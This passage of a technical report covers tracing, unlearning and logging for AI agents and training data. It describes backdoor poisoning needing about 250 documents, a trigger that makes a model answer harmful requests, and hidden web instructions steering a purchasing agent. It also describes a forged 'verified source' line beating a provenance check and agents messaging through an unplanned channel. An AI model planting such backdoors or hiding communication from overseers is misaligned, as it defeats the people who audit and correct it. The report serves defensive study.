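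Some of the methods worked well against one type of attack, but none matched retraining across all of them. When 1,250 poisoned images had cut the classifier's accuracy to 69.6%, more training on the clean images raised it to 86.7%, compared with 89.2% for retraining. But the same method usually failed against attacks on specific targets. Reversing the training steps worked against some poisons in the image classifier but not in GPT-2.

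The usual check on unlearning would have missed many of these failures. It tests whether an outsider could tell that an example was in the training data, and most of the methods did well on it. Pawelczyk and colleagues also added faint random noise to some training inputs and tested whether the model still responded to that particular noise after unlearning. By this test, none of the methods had completely removed the influence.

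Unlearning methods may fail to remove the effect of poisoned examples for two reasons. Poisoned examples may move the weights further than ordinary ones, so undoing the change takes more steps than the methods allow. They may also move the weights in a direction that clean data hardly affect, so more training on clean data doesn't move the weights back. Experiments with much simpler models supported both ideas.

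*MUBox* (2025), which also tested image classifiers, found some promise in unlearning as a remedy for poison, but its success varied greatly with the type of attack. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* reports that one method, SSD, removed a backdoor from an image classifier when the researchers knew only 10% of the poisoned examples, whereas retraining would have needed the full list. Schoepf and Foster improved on SSD, cutting the average loss of accuracy from 5.68% to 1.41%. But SSD was one of the eight methods that fell short in tests by Pawelczyk and colleagues, so success against one attack is weak evidence of success against another.

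*Position* (2026), a critique of how researchers use the word "unlearning", recommends poisoning as a test because it shows whether a behaviour has gone, not just whether the model has stopped repeating certain text. The firm could pass a test for repeated text by teaching its model never to name X, even if the model still avoided Y for this part. A repair by MEMOREPAIR, which can adjust a model's weights to fix a learned skill, would also need the poisoning test. With only 10,000 examples, the firm would do better to retrain.

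### Finding the responsible examples

So far the engineer has known which examples were bad. If there is only a wrong answer to start from, *training-data attribution* tries to find the examples behind it. It estimates how an output would change if a training example were missing or counted for more, much as context attribution does for passages in a prompt. The best-known method uses *influence functions*:

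```
influence = g(answer)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · g(example)
```

Here *g* is the direction in which a small change to the weights would most increase the probability of a text. If the directions for the example and the bad answer are similar, training on the example probably made the answer more likely. *H* corrects for how much the model's total error changes as the weights move in each direction. It has a row and a column for every weight, so a model with 8 billion weights would give it 6.4 × 10¹⁹ entries. Researchers have to approximate it because it is so large.

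*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) notes that an ordinary keyword search is more accurate than methods of this kind on some benchmarks and less accurate on others. It also finds that these methods do worse when several documents repeat the same fact or when other documents look similar. Both problems would arise in the example, because the 20 pairs from M1 repeat one another and the firm's other notes about X would look similar.

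Scale is another difficulty. *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution* (2025) tested a method on Llama3-8B-Instruct with 99,642 passages of 512 tokens each, or about 51 million tokens in total. FineWeb, a public pretraining dataset, has up to 15 trillion, roughly 300,000 times as many. The researchers also assumed that the model had trained on those passages. To check a result, they trained the model for one more step on the top-ranked passage and measured whether the text being traced became more probable. This shows that the passage can have an effect, but not that it caused the original output.

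A stronger check is to remove the top-ranked examples and retrain. *Toward Efficient Influence Function* (2025) did this with models of 1.4 and 6.9 billion parameters and found that removing a small share of the examples made little difference, because each example contributes less as the dataset grows. The check also takes a lot of computation. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how models learn grammar, used about 5,700 GPU-hours for it, or nearly eight months on a single GPU.

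*Poison traceback* starts from an input that the model got wrong and looks for the poisoned training examples responsible. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (2024) describes two such methods. Poison Forensics repeatedly divides the training examples into groups and discards some of the groups, while GAS uses a modified influence score. Both did less well when the training data were unbalanced.

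The task is easier when the bad text is in a document collection. The system in *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* removes suspicious texts and searches again until none remain among the top results, without retraining anything.

Looking for the source that supplied the bad examples can be more practical than looking for each example. Because the effects of individual examples are so hard to separate, Huang and colleagues trained one model on each original source and compared each model with the shared starting model. *UTrace* (2024) traces poison to the party that supplied it. Its tests covered ten attacks on image, text and malware classifiers, mostly with ten data owners, one to four of them malicious. FLForensics covers training in which the participants keep their data private and share only their changes to the model. The server has to save some of these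 changes during training because it can't reconstruct them afterwards.

### How few documents a backdoor needs

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a few bad documents make a difference among billions of good ones. It used *backdoors*, hidden behaviours that appear only when the input contains a certain trigger.

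They trained 72 models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They trained every size on about 20 tokens of text per parameter (260 billion tokens for the largest), and also tried half and double that ratio with the two smallest sizes. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. These documents were meant to make the model write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared.

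The attack's success depended on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their share of the training data. It worked on models of every size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. The 250 documents came to 420,000 tokens, which was 0.00016% of the training data for the largest model and 0.0035% for the smallest.

Souly and colleagues got a similar result with fine-tuning. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to answer harmful requests when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the number of poisoned examples they needed.

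A rule that accepts a dataset if less than 0.1% of it is bad would therefore not protect against this attack. A content filter has to leave fewer of the attacker's documents than the attack needs. If an attacker plants 2,500 and the filter catches 90%, 250 remain. Random tokens are easy to filter out, but a well-written page that praises supplier X is not.

If the developer had recorded where each document came from, removing everything from the attacker's websites would work however the documents were worded. It wouldn't work if the attacker had used a trusted site. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of the text in Wikipedia. To remove only the poison, the developer would need to know who had made each edit.

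Souly and colleagues tested only a few simple backdoors, and more complex behaviour may need more examples. In one test, the backdoor slowly weakened as the model trained on more clean data. The researchers also didn't test whether backdoors planted in initial training survive the post-training that turns a model into an assistant.

An ordinary false fact may also behave differently from a backdoor. Clean documents don't contain the trigger, so they don't contradict the backdoor, whereas the firm's other notes might well contradict M1. But generating training data can multiply one mistake. If the firm had written 300 pairs from each note instead of 20, M1 alone would have supplied more examples than the 250 documents in the experiment.

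### Traits that pass through unrelated data

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes an effect that Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 and called *subliminal learning*. They told one model that it was obsessed with cats, then had it continue sequences of numbers, such as "845, 778, 982". A second model, fine-tuned only on these sequences, sometimes showed the same preference, naming the cat as its favourite animal and writing replies such as "Purrfect!"

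The sequences never mention cats, so a filter that looks for cats could not have caught this. A provenance record could have caught it if it listed the model that generated the numbers and the instructions that model received.

Researchers have found the effect in GPT-4o, the GPT-4.1 models and two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Gemma-3-4B-it. It doesn't appear every time, and it may depend on how the second model learns. The 2026 paper attributes the effect to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so the paper concentrates on open models, and it is harder to tell whether LoRA also explains the effect in the GPT models.

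Until the conditions are clearer, the firm has a reason to trace everything its fine-tuned model generated, even on other subjects. Suppose that model also wrote practice invoices to train an accounting model. A search of the invoices for X might find nothing, but the engineer could still trace the influence to the accounting model using a record of which model wrote them. A preference for one supplier might not spread the way a love of cats did, but the engineer could test for it by asking the accounting model to choose between X and Y.

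## Whether the record is complete and can be trusted

Every trace, quarantine and replay described so far starts from a provenance record. A real record may lack some links, someone may have altered or forged others, and the firm may have had to delete part of it to protect privacy.

### Missing links

A forward trace from D1 stops wherever the record is missing a link. Suppose the buyer copies a sentence from S1 into a chat message, and a colleague pastes it into a prompt for another agent. The second agent's log shows only that a person entered some text. A link is also missing if one agent saves a file in a shared folder and another opens it without logging where it came from, or if an outside service returns a result without listing the data it used.

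If the software captures each link with a probability of 0.95, a trace along a single path has about a 0.60 probability (0.95¹⁰) of reaching a descendant ten links away. Raising that probability to 0.95 would require capturing about 99.5% of links.

M1 is easier to find because D1 reaches S1 by two paths, one through E1 and C1 and the other through E2:

```
trace reaches S1:  1 − (1 − 0.95³)(1 − 0.95²) ≈ 0.986
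trace reaches M1:  0.986 · 0.95 ≈ 0.937
```

Most of the remaining risk comes from the link between S1 and M1, because both paths depend on it. If the firm can check only one kind of link carefully, it should check what the agent writes to memory.

These calculations assume that the software misses links at random, but it tends to miss them in groups. For instance, if nobody has connected the recorder to the chat service, it misses every message. The true capture rate is also hard to measure. An engineer who checks 100 links by hand and finds five missing can conclude only that the rate is probably between 89% and 98%. At those rates, the chance that all ten links in a chain were recorded is between about 30% and 80%.

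*NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) measured how complete one system's records were in ten test scenarios, in which agents collected evidence and decided whether a software release should go ahead. The system recorded every expected model call and every call made through MCP, a common protocol for connecting agents to tools. But its records were only 65% complete when measured against all the kinds of evidence each scenario should have produced, because it doesn't yet capture some kinds of event. Comparing the records with a list of expected events also revealed that an earlier version had missed three kinds of evidence without reporting an error.

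NovaFabric also drops events when its local storage is full, so that recording never delays the agent. A firm that cares more about a complete record than about speed would have to make the agent wait.

How much a gap in the record matters depends on what the record is used for. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) cites a study in which a shared memory store could block the leaks it was tested on only when it recorded 75% to 90% of lineage. Repair needs a more complete record, since MEMOREPAIR left most of the affected artifacts available when 5% of links were missing.

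Shah and Kathrotia also tested how missing links affect the search for a fault's cause. They introduced faults into 120 runs and recorded every transfer of data between the agent's prompt, history, memory and environment. Their software identified the step that caused the fault in 98.3% of runs with the full record, 48.3% without the links between inputs and outputs, and 10.8% with an OpenTelemetry-style monitoring log. They designed the record and chose the faults themselves, so it would probably do less well on faults they hadn't thought of.

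### Paths that nobody planned to record

Influence can also travel by a path the firm doesn't know about. In August 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages through a channel nobody had planned.

Even a full copy of the prompt can omit something that influenced the output. A server that runs a language model often stores its intermediate calculations for earlier text, called the *KV cache*, so that it doesn't have to repeat them. If an agent abandons part of a run and goes back to an earlier point, the software may remove the abandoned text from the prompt but leave its calculations on the server. Shah and Kathrotia describe a study of seven families of open models in which these leftover calculations changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 cases. Rebuilding the cache fixed all 25. They expect the problem mainly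 on servers that keep a session open after the agent goes back. The purchasing firm could therefore replay a run without D1 and still get an answer that D1 had influenced.

A firm can close many gaps in its record of actions by controlling credentials. *Proof of Execution* (Rhodes and Kang, 2026) proposes that only one component should hold the credentials for making changes, and that the system should record each action before it takes effect. If the purchasing agent can't log in to X's ordering system itself, it can't place an order that bypasses the log. The paper's proof still includes a separate term for the chance that an action goes unrecorded, which depends on how well the firm manages its credentials.

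Passwords help less with reading, because anyone can open D1 and paste its contents. The software can at least record pasted text as having an unknown source, then compare its hash with those of stored artifacts. An exact copy of S1 would match, but a single copied sentence would match only if the software had also stored hashes of individual sentences. The firm can also compare its log with records it doesn't control. For example, an invoice from X with no matching order in the log means something is missing.

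### Recognising text that has lost its record

A *watermark* is a pattern in the content itself, so it can survive when someone copies text without its record. One common method uses a secret key to divide the possible next tokens into two halves, often called green and red, with a different division at each position. The model then slightly favours green tokens. A reader wouldn't notice, but software with the key can count them. Ordinary text should be about half green, so for *g* green tokens out of *T* the usual score is

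```
z = (g − T/2) / √(T/4)
```

A 200-token text with 140 green tokens scores 5.7, which would be extremely unlikely by chance. If a paraphrase leaves only 110 green tokens, the score drops to 1.4, which many ordinary texts would reach. Light editing leaves more of the pattern in place than a full rewrite does.

Watermarks are hard to detect in short texts, even unedited ones. If every token is green, the score is √*T*, so a text needs at least 16 tokens to reach a threshold of 4. M1, "Buy this part from X", is too short, and the figure in E1 is even shorter. The agent's own model also chooses new tokens when it writes S1 from D1, so any watermark on D1 is likely to disappear.

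A *content credential* is a signed record, attached to a file, of who or what made it and how people have edited it since. The main standard is C2PA. The signature covers a hash of the content, so verification fails if someone edits the file in software that doesn't support the standard. Software that supports it can add a new signed entry for the edit. But copied text and screenshots don't carry the credential.

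Neither a watermark nor a credential would have caught the false defect rate. A watermark can show that a certain model probably wrote a page, and a credential can show that X published it, but the rate could be false in both cases. If X had signed a data sheet that gave the rate as 2%, the firm could at least prove later what X had claimed. The firm could infer little from a missing watermark or credential, since most human writing has neither.

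### Detecting changes to the log

Suppose that before O1 went out, the software warned the buyer that the 2% had only one source, and the buyer approved the order anyway. After the faulty parts arrive, the buyer might want to remove the warning from the log.

Wang and colleagues found that the descriptions of the systems they reviewed don't show that the traces are *tamper-evident*, meaning that later changes would be detectable. As the systems are described, whoever runs the agent could edit, shorten or reorder the log undetected. That may be acceptable for debugging, when the same people write and read the log, but an outside auditor would have to trust the operator.

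A *hash chain* makes such changes detectable by including the hash of each entry in the next:

```
h1 = hash("buyer warned: 2% has one source")
h2 = hash("buyer approved O1" + h1)
h3 = hash("O1 sent to X" + h2)
```

If the buyer changes the warning, h1 changes and no longer matches the value stored in the next entry. A buyer who controls the whole log can also recalculate h2 and h3 to hide the change, so someone else has to hold a copy of a recent hash.

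*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a later system that does this by publishing hashes. The system combines the hashes of each batch of 100 entries in pairs, then keeps pairing the results until one hash remains. This structure is called a *Merkle tree*, and the last hash is its root. Anyone with the root can check that an entry belongs to the batch using about seven other hashes, without reading the other 99 entries. The system adds the previous batch's hash to each root and publishes the result on a blockchain, a public ledger that no single party controls.

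Bindschaedler and colleagues made each kind of change at ten places in a log of 10,000 simulated events. The table shows how often the system detected it:

| Change | Hash chain only | With Merkle trees | With published hashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing an entry | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Deleting an entry | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Swapping entries | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Keeping two versions of the log | 0% | 0% | 100% |

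A hash chain can't detect changes to its last entry, because no later entry contains that entry's hash. It also can't detect that an operator has shown one consistent log to one party and a different one to an auditor. If the operator publishes a hash of the log, others can check which version the operator committed to.

Recording took about 48 microseconds per event. Bindschaedler and colleagues estimate that publishing hashes for 100,000 events would cost $2.30 on a cheaper network built on Ethereum, or $6,885 on Ethereum itself. At one event per second, the system would publish every 100 seconds, and an intruder could still rewrite any events recorded since the last publication. If the firm needs the log only for its own audits, Bindschaedler and colleagues recommend a hash chain on storage that doesn't allow overwriting, without a blockchain.

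None of this recovers an action that was never recorded. Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly don't promise completeness. If an action bypasses the recorder, it leaves no entry, so the hashes will all still match.

### What a signature proves

A *digital signature* uses a private key to mark a piece of data, and anyone with the matching public key can check the mark. A valid signature proves that someone with the private key signed exactly this data, but not that the data are true. The firm's recorder could correctly sign an entry giving E1 as 2%, since that is what the agent extracted from D1.

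NovaFabric signs each finished run and adds a timestamp from an outside service. It detected all three kinds of tampering in its tests, but Seyedkazemi Ardebili warns that a person with the signing key can sign a false record, and no later check will reveal it.

An attacker without a key may try to fake a record in plain text. D1 could contain the line "Source: national registry, verified", and a program that doesn't verify it might accept it. In a study that Shah and Kathrotia describe, one planted line defeated a simple provenance check in most of the runs that the check would otherwise have flagged. The remedy was to link each result to the tool call that fetched it and ignore any statement in the result about its own origin.

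Some model providers already sign part of what their models produce. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), Anthropic signs its models' reasoning so that its own service can recognise the text when a developer sends it back. Outsiders can't verify these signatures, so the firm couldn't use them to prove to X that a particular model had recommended the order.

Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, proposes that the service an agent calls, rather than the agent's operator, should sign the record. The service signs a receipt containing hashes of the request and the response, encrypts it so that only the agent's owner can read it, and publishes it in a public log. If X issued such a receipt for O1, the buyer couldn't later hide the order by editing the firm's own log.

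Figuera acknowledges that an action involving no outside service leaves no receipt, that a service could conspire with the operator, and that services have no reason to issue receipts today. X might be willing to sign a receipt for an order it received. It would have less reason to sign one confirming that it showed the agent a defect rate of 2%, because the firm could use that receipt against it.

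### Proving which program ran

A signature also doesn't show how the signer produced the data. To show this, a firm can use a *trusted execution environment*, which *AI Identity* (2026) describes as a hardware-isolated area that protects the code and data inside it. *Remote attestation* lets someone without access to the machine check which code is running there.

*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) uses attestation to prove that an agent's answers passed through a particular safety filter. The agent runs inside a wrapper program that handles everything going in and out. With each answer, the user receives a signed document containing a hash of the input and answer and a code that identifies the wrapper program. The user can check the hash against the text and the code against the published program.

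The purchasing firm could run its recorder in the same way, so that an auditor would know an unmodified recorder had logged the extraction. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest this to make their recorder harder to bypass, but they haven't built it. The attested record would still give X's defect rate as 2%, because attestation doesn't check whether the web page is true, only which program ran. Wang and colleagues note that an attested trace can contain an incorrect judgment that one artifact supports another.

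Attestation is also harder when several agents work together. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026) explains that current methods mainly let one party check one protected environment. If agent A has checked agent B, and B has checked C, it isn't clear when a user who trusts A should also trust C.

### Lessons from software supply chains

Anyone who downloads a program similarly needs to know that nobody tampered with it between the source code and the download. With *in-toto*, a framework for this purpose, the project's owner signs a plan that lists the steps and who may carry out each one. Whoever carries out a step signs a statement listing the hashes of its input and output files. The user's software then checks the signatures against the plan and checks that the files leaving one step match those entering the next.

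*SLSA* (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) grades how far a user can rely on such records. At build level 1, the developer provides a record of how the program was made. At level 2, the service that built the program signs the record. At level 3, the service also prevents the build steps from accessing the signing key. The equivalent for the purchasing firm would be a recorder whose signing key the agent can't use, even if a hidden instruction on D1 takes control of the agent.

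This approach suits fine-tuning because the steps are known in advance. A signed statement could list the hashes of the original model, the training program, the 10,000 question-and-answer pairs and the new weights. When M1 turned out to be wrong, the firm could prove which version of the model had trained on the 20 pairs that came from it.

This approach suits an agent's run less well, because the model chooses the steps as it goes. Seyedkazemi Ardebili objects to using the frameworks unchanged for this reason, and Rhodes and Kang point out that the frameworks cover how a program was built but not what it did afterwards. Rhodes and Kang start from a contract that lists what the agent may do, and require a signed permission within that contract for each action.

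NovaFabric borrows in-toto's format for signed statements but applies it to a finished run. It packages the run with its links so that an outsider can check everything with standard tools, though nobody outside the project has tried this yet.

### Private data in the trace

A full trace may contain customers' messages, passwords and confidential prices. Wang and colleagues note that protecting this material conflicts with tamper-evidence, because a firm may withhold the parts that a verifier needs.

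A request to delete personal data can conflict with keeping a complete record. Suppose the hidden instruction to prefer X arrived in an email from one of X's sales staff, who later asks the firm to erase their personal data. Erasing the email could destroy the evidence of who planted the instruction. Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to erasure, with exceptions that include data a firm needs for a legal claim. The firm might therefore be able to keep the email for a claim against X, but the chance that it might be useful one day would not be a good enough reason.

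Deleting an entry from a hash chain would also look like tampering. Bindschaedler and colleagues avoid this by keeping only hashes and basic details in the chain and storing the encrypted contents separately. As in LinEra, destroying the key makes the contents unreadable, and the hashes in the chain still match. An engineer could still trace from D1 through the erased artifact to M1, but could no longer read the artifact's contents.

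Their system calculates each event's key from a key for its batch. An auditor who needs three events can receive just those three keys, without being able to read the rest. But the firm can't erase an event by deleting only its key, because anyone with the batch key can recalculate it. The system calculates the batch key from a master secret, so proper erasure would mean replacing that secret too. Giving each event its own random key would make erasure simpler, but the firm would have to store more keys. Bindschaedler and colleagues don't claim that destroying keys is enough to satisfy the GDPR.

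The hashes that remain can reveal short secrets. If Alice's door code has four digits, an attacker can hash all 10,000 possibilities and see which one matches. For sensitive identifiers, Shah and Kathrotia suggest *keyed hashes*, which nobody can reproduce without a secret key.

Another option is to remove secrets before storing the trace. NovaFabric does this and signs a statement of what it removed. In a test, it removed all 14 types of planted credential and kept all nine harmless decoys. This was after its rules had been repaired, and Seyedkazemi Ardebili had withdrawn an earlier measurement because the test data were faulty. Rules for recognising credentials would probably still miss a door code in an ordinary sentence.

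Shah and Kathrotia argue that a firm must keep the parts of an agent's history that fed into a memory for as long as the memory exists. A rule that deletes all logs after six months would violate this requirement. The agent read D1 in July, so the record linking D1 to M1 would be deleted in January, while the note could keep influencing orders for years.

### What the law and official guidance ask for

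Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks from the system and major changes to it, and monitor how it works in use. Articles 19 and 26 require the provider and the organisation using the system to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless another law, such as data protection law, provides otherwise.

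These duties don't apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amending law delayed the rules for high-risk systems. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers. An agent that buys ordinary parts would probably not count as high-risk, but one that ranks job applicants would.

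Article 12 also doesn't require a link from each artifact to its parents, which a forward trace needs. Bindschaedler and colleagues note that it doesn't prescribe cryptographic protection against tampering either. A firm could comply by keeping a list of events and still be unable to find M1.

Some industries have their own expectations. Rhodes and Kang cite a December 2025 report from FINRA, which oversees US brokerage firms. The report was FINRA's first to set out what firms should consider when supervising, testing and keeping records of AI agents that carry out several steps by themselves.

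*AI Data Security*, published in May 2025 by the US agencies NSA and CISA with partners in the United States, Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, gives the most direct official advice on provenance. It is not legally binding. It recommends tracking where data came from and logging their path through an AI system, in a signed database where entries can be added but not changed. It also advises using hashes to check that data haven't changed in storage or transit, signing each approved revision of a dataset, and deleting data securely. Following this advice would help the firm prove which version of D1 its agent had read. Tracing the false rate into M1 would also require a record of what each model call read and wrote.

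RAND's *Data Provenance*, an undated page in a guide to AI security, recommends checking documents through their metadata, hashes, signatures, certificates and watermarks. It draws much of this advice from companies that work in the field. Its list of tools includes a *machine learning bill of materials*, an inventory of the models and datasets in a system. RAND also suggests scoring sources by how well they fit the topic and by signs of authority, such as citations or the institution behind them. D1 might well have scored highly on topic, since it was the supplier's own page about the part.
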